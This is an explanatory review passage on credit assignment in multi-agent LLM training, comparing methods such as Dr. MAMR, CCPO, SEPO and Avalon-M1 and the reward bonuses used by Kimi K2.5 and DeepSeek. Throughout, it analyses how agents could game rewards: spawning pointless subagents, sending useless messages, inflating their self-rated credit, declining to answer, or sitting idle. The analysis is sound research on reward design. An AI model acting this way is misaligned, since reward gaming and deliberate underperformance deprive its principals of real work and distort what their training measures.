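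Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by how much the model's predictions for the next message changed when they hid one of that agent's messages from the model. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

They compared four versions of the team on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems:

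| Team | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 75.0% |
| **Trained with ReMA** | 74.4% |
| **Trained with ReMA, plus a prompt against lazy replies** | 75.6% |
| **Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, Dr. MAMR** | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, so it is weak evidence that the idle agent did any harm. Across seven tests, the ReMA team scored 52.0% on average, slightly better than the untrained team's 50.2%. But a single trained model scored 55.1%, and Dr. MAMR scored 58.4%. Laziness may not be the only reason for ReMA's low scores, because its training was also unstable, with its reward dropping to zero after 150 steps.

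Influence also differs from contribution. A wrong calculation that misleads the planner has a large influence, while a correct check that confirms the planner's result may have very little. A difference reward would separate these cases because it depends on whether the team's answer gets better or worse.

ReMA had no per-agent bonus, so the reasoning agent's behavior looks like laziness from a poor learning signal rather than free-riding.

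Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training formula, which divides the signal from each exchange by its number of turns to stop long exchanges from dominating. If a successful exchange has an advantage of 1, each turn counts for 1/2 when there are two turns but only 1/4 when there are four. Early in training, exchanges with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so their successes were reinforced more strongly per turn.

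This explanation is incomplete because the division also affects failures. Zhang and colleagues say that short failures are penalized less than long ones, but their theorem implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, each turn counts for −1/2 in the short exchange and −1/4 in the long one. GRPO measures advantages relative to the group's average, so the effects on successes and failures cancel out if short and long exchanges both succeed at the average rate. The division favors short exchanges only from points where the team is doing better than its average on that question, and favors long ones from points where it is doing worse.

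There is better evidence that removing the division helps in practice. When Zhang and colleagues put it back into Dr. MAMR, scores fell on all four tests they reported, including from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Removing it reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so they also gave each message its own credit:

A_step = A + αC + βS.

A is the advantage from the team's outcome, C is the message's influence on the next message, and S is a reward for restarting. The weights α and β set the size of the C and S terms. The program averages C over similar messages in other attempts to make it less noisy. A restart lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier messages and begin again. S is positive if discarding them made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

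The influence term is itself an arbitrary bonus, because it depends on what the agent writes and no later deduction cancels it. Suppose a success has an advantage 2 points higher than a failure, and a more forceful style raises C by 2 but lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points. The agent loses 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 from the outcome and gains 2α from influence, so it does better with the forceful style if α is above 0.05, even though the team does worse.

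No such conflict is visible in the scores, and removing the influence term lowered the OlympiadBench result to 45.3%. Both agents' influence also rose during training with Dr. MAMR, but that is what the bonus rewards, so the rise doesn't show that their messages became more useful. (The printed formula for C would give a message a *lower* score for making the next one more likely. The program presumably reverses the sign.)

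### Bonuses for delegating and communicating

Other developers add bonuses to make a model use its teammates at all. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that can act as an *orchestrator*, splitting a task among subagents that work in parallel. Zhang's survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), calls the model the clearest public example of trained orchestration among the works it covers.

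Early in training, an orchestrator can fall into a habit of doing everything itself, which Moonshot's developers call "serial collapse". They counter this with a bonus for creating subagents. But such a bonus can be collected without doing anything useful. If a success is worth 1 and each subagent brings 0.05, for instance, twenty pointless subagents are worth as much as completing the task. The developers therefore added a second bonus for the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The full reward is

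r = λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures how well the team did the task. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training.

The second bonus can't guarantee that subtasks are useful, because a subagent can also finish a trivial one. This is why it matters that the bonuses fade and that there is a limit on *critical steps*, which count the orchestrator's steps and those of only the longest-running subagent at each stage. If one agent needs 12 steps to search a set of sources, three subagents might each search a third of them in 4 steps. With one step by the orchestrator, that makes 5 critical steps. Extra subagents don't help unless they shorten the longest search. The limit therefore gives the orchestrator a reason to delegate even after the bonuses are gone.

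Only the orchestrator is trained. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training program treats their replies as part of the environment. Moonshot's developers chose this because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did. Fixed subagents cannot learn to free-ride. In serial collapse, the orchestrator does too much of the work, which is closer to a poor convention than to free-riding. The first bonus is meant to move the orchestrator away from this behavior.

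On searches that cover many sources, the trained system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised a score for finding the right items from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results compare a team with a single agent, so they don't show how much the bonuses contributed.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar reward for a lead agent and the teammates it creates. The reward combines task performance, a "collaboration bonus" for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for latency. Latency is the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps, calculated from the amount of text and the time spent using tools.

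The penalty discourages messages that delay the rest of the team. But a pointless message outside the longest chain adds no latency, so an agent could still collect a bonus for it. A bonus shared equally by all agents may lead the whole team to send too many messages, but no agent gains at a teammate's expense. If each agent gets a bonus for its own messages, it may do better by writing messages than by doing its part of the task.

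In preliminary tests, the best teams did better than the best single agents at every time limit. After eight hours on ProgramBench, a programming test, 30.0% of the teams' attempts came close to a perfect score, compared with 20.4% for single agents. As with Kimi K2.5, these results don't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of having a team.

### Separate credit for each role

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, argue that a shared reward can encourage free-riding because it doesn't show who helped. They trained pairs of agents in which a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. They tested two ways of giving the agents different rewards.

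Their first method, CCPO, gives the Thinker a difference reward. The Solver also answers each question without seeing the Thinker's message. The program subtracts that answer's score from the team's score, so the Thinker gets 1 if only the team's answer is correct, −1 if only the Solver's separate answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. The program then rescales these numbers. The Thinker can't affect the separate answer, so the Thinker's incentives still match the team's.

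The same method doesn't work for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no final answer. Its reward instead combines the team's score with the score of its separate answer, which counts for more when the Thinker has seldom helped in the past. The separate answer's score is not a difference reward, because the team never submits that answer.

In the other method, SEPO, the agents rate their own and each other's contributions. The program turns the ratings into shares that add up to 1, then subtracts each agent's average share over the group of attempts from its share in the current attempt to get a difference, d. The agent's reward is 1 + 0.2d if the final answer is correct and −1 − 0.2d if it is wrong, so an agent with a share above its average gets a larger reward for success and a larger penalty for failure.

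Because d is always between −1 and 1, a correct answer is worth at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most −0.8. This caps the bonus but leaves some room for conflict. If the team succeeds 80% of the time, an agent that raises its share by 0.5 without changing its work gains 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06 on average. If training also affects how the agents rate themselves, they can gain by claiming credit when the team usually succeeds and avoiding it when the team usually fails.

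Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a shared reward under GRPO. AMC23 and AIME25 are math competitions, Gaokao2023 uses Chinese university entrance exams, and MinervaMath is another math test. Each cell gives the percentage correct with the shared reward, then with CCPO:

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME25 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | 60.0, 61.0 | 20.0, 35.0 | – | 43.9, 41.6 | 13.6, 14.7 |
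| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 51.8, 53.4 | 25.0, 35.0 | – | 38.7, 39.5 | 16.5, 20.2 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 75.4, 77.6 | 57.5, 45.0 | 13.3, 10.0 | 57.7, 59.7 | 24.6, 26.1 |
| **Qwen3 4B** | 78.0, 79.4 | 42.5, 52.5 | 13.3, 6.7 | 58.7, 57.4 | 26.8, 27.9 |

CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all those on MATH500 and MinervaMath. With GSPO, a different training algorithm, it did better in 7 of 15, worse in 5 and tied in 3. SEPO did better in 6, worse in 3 and tied in 6. CCPO lowered the MATH500 score of one model, OLMo 3 7B, from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and CCPO used extra computation for the separate answers, so small differences are weak evidence.

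They also removed the Thinker from three teams trained with CCPO. Accuracy fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points, which shows that the Solvers made some use of the Thinkers' messages. They don't report the same test for teams trained with a shared reward, which would have shown whether those Thinkers were idle.

Agents with separate rewards can also learn to avoid work. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a searcher that collects documents and a generator that answers a question from them. The generator gets 1 for a correct answer if the documents are sufficient, and 1 for declining to answer if they are not. The searcher gets 1 if the documents are sufficient and the generator doesn't decline. These rewards replace the team reward, so nothing else rewards the generator for attempting an answer.

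Suppose the generator estimates a 60% chance that the documents are sufficient, and a 50% chance of answering correctly if they are. Answering earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, while declining earns 0.4, so the generator does better by declining even though the team then has no chance of a correct answer. Park and colleagues expected this problem, so they added irrelevant documents to sufficient sets to teach the generator to answer from messy evidence too.

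With this correction, their team averaged 42.3% on seven question-answering tests with one model and 47.2% with another, compared with 40.3% and 45.6% for the best alternatives. When the searcher's reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, it learned to search more slowly and the team did worse. These results are good evidence that role-specific rewards can help, but the designer has to work out what each role gains by doing less.

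### Nine agents with one shared advantage

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained much larger teams without estimating any agent's contribution. One agent, the CEO, can hire up to eight specialists. They all use the same weights, communicate on a message board and work on shared files. The program adds up everything the team earns before a deadline, converts the total into one advantage, and applies it to all the text the agents wrote.

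Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% across single agents and three sizes of team. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%, and the share with at least one review of a teammate's work rose from 40% to 67%. We would expect both shares to fall if the shared reward had taught specialists to sit idle, although an offer of help does not prove that a specialist contributed anything useful.

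Larger teams did not always score higher. The table shows the trained model's results on four tests, one each for mathematical proofs and professional work, and two for programming. In the last two rows, a single agent wrote as much text as the team of up to eight hires, or eight agents worked separately and the same model chose one of their answers:

| Setup | IMO-ProofBench Advanced | JobBench | SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Hard) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
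|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 23.8% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| **Up to 2 hires** | 43.7% | 30.3% | 35.3% | 46.1% |
| **Up to 4 hires** | 45.2% | 34.2% | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| **Up to 8 hires** | 39.0% | 37.0% | 23.5% | 41.6% |
| **One agent, more text** | 38.8% | 33.0% | 29.4% | 42.7% |
| **Eight separate agents** | 34.8% | 25.2% | 25.5% | 49.4% |

Giving a single agent more text recovered about four fifths of the gain in cases where the largest team did better. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the time. Its lower scores in programming don't necessarily mean that some agents were idle, because coordination also takes time. On long tasks in training, coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight.

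Besides the task's outcome, the reward included a penalty for teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, which has much the same purpose as Kimi K2.5's bonus for creating subagents. It also included penalties for failed tool calls, proportional to the length of the text in which the error occurred. If these penalties apply only to the agent that made the error, an agent risks losing a little of its own reward whenever it uses tools, and it can avoid this by doing less.

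In some tasks where rewards could be negative, Zarov and colleagues excluded attempts that earned nothing, to discourage inaction. A shared reward doesn't prevent such inaction, because the whole team can do better by doing nothing when trying is likely to lose points.

Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison team with per-agent credit, and they lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks. Their results show that one shared advantage is enough to train a useful team of up to nine agents, but not that it works as well as per-agent credit would, or that all nine agents contribute.

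Training on a shared reward also did not make the agents reliably cooperative when their payoffs were separate. Zarov and colleagues tested the model in a public goods game, in which each player can keep its money or contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Average contributions peaked at 81% of the players' money at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about half. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. In a stag hunt, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasons, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the smaller, guaranteed payoff.

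### Does a shared reward cause free-riding?

Li and colleagues' concern about shared rewards is compatible with Zarov and colleagues' success with one. A fully shared reward gives agents no incentive to shirk. It does give idle agents undeserved credit, which makes learning noisier, but the noise averages out over enough attempts.

The experiments differed greatly in how much averaging they did. Zarov and colleagues used between 200 and 900 groups of 16 attempts for each update, and say their method needed large batches. Li and colleagues used a batch size of 64, with four attempts per question. Separate credit may therefore matter more in smaller training runs, though nobody has tested this by varying both the batch size and the type of credit. Zarov and colleagues also cite older results on the video game StarCraft, in which agents with shared weights and only a team reward matched methods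 designed for credit assignment.

Even in Li and colleagues' experiments, the shared reward accounted for most of the improvement in one case, raising Qwen3 4B's MATH500 score from 46.4% to 78.0%, compared with 79.4% for CCPO. Zeng and colleagues found that a shared reward can also teach agents distinct roles. In one of their teams, a generator wrote answers and an evaluator decided whether to send them back. The evaluator learned to return unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. With separate weights and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this team solved 57.6% of the math problems, compared with 49.9% for a single trained model.

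Their other two kinds of team had no such advantage, as a model trained alone and then placed in every role did at least as well. One capable model can solve many math problems by itself, so a second agent has little to add. An idle agent in such a team may look like a serious failure in a plot of each agent's influence but make the team miss only a few more answers.

This also makes such teams sensitive to private bonuses. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker, the team's accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. If a correct answer is worth 1, the Thinker's work added an average of 0.014 to 0.046 per question. A private bonus of 0.05 for sending a blank message, perhaps intended to save tokens, is larger than that, so by the deviation test the Thinker would stop working.
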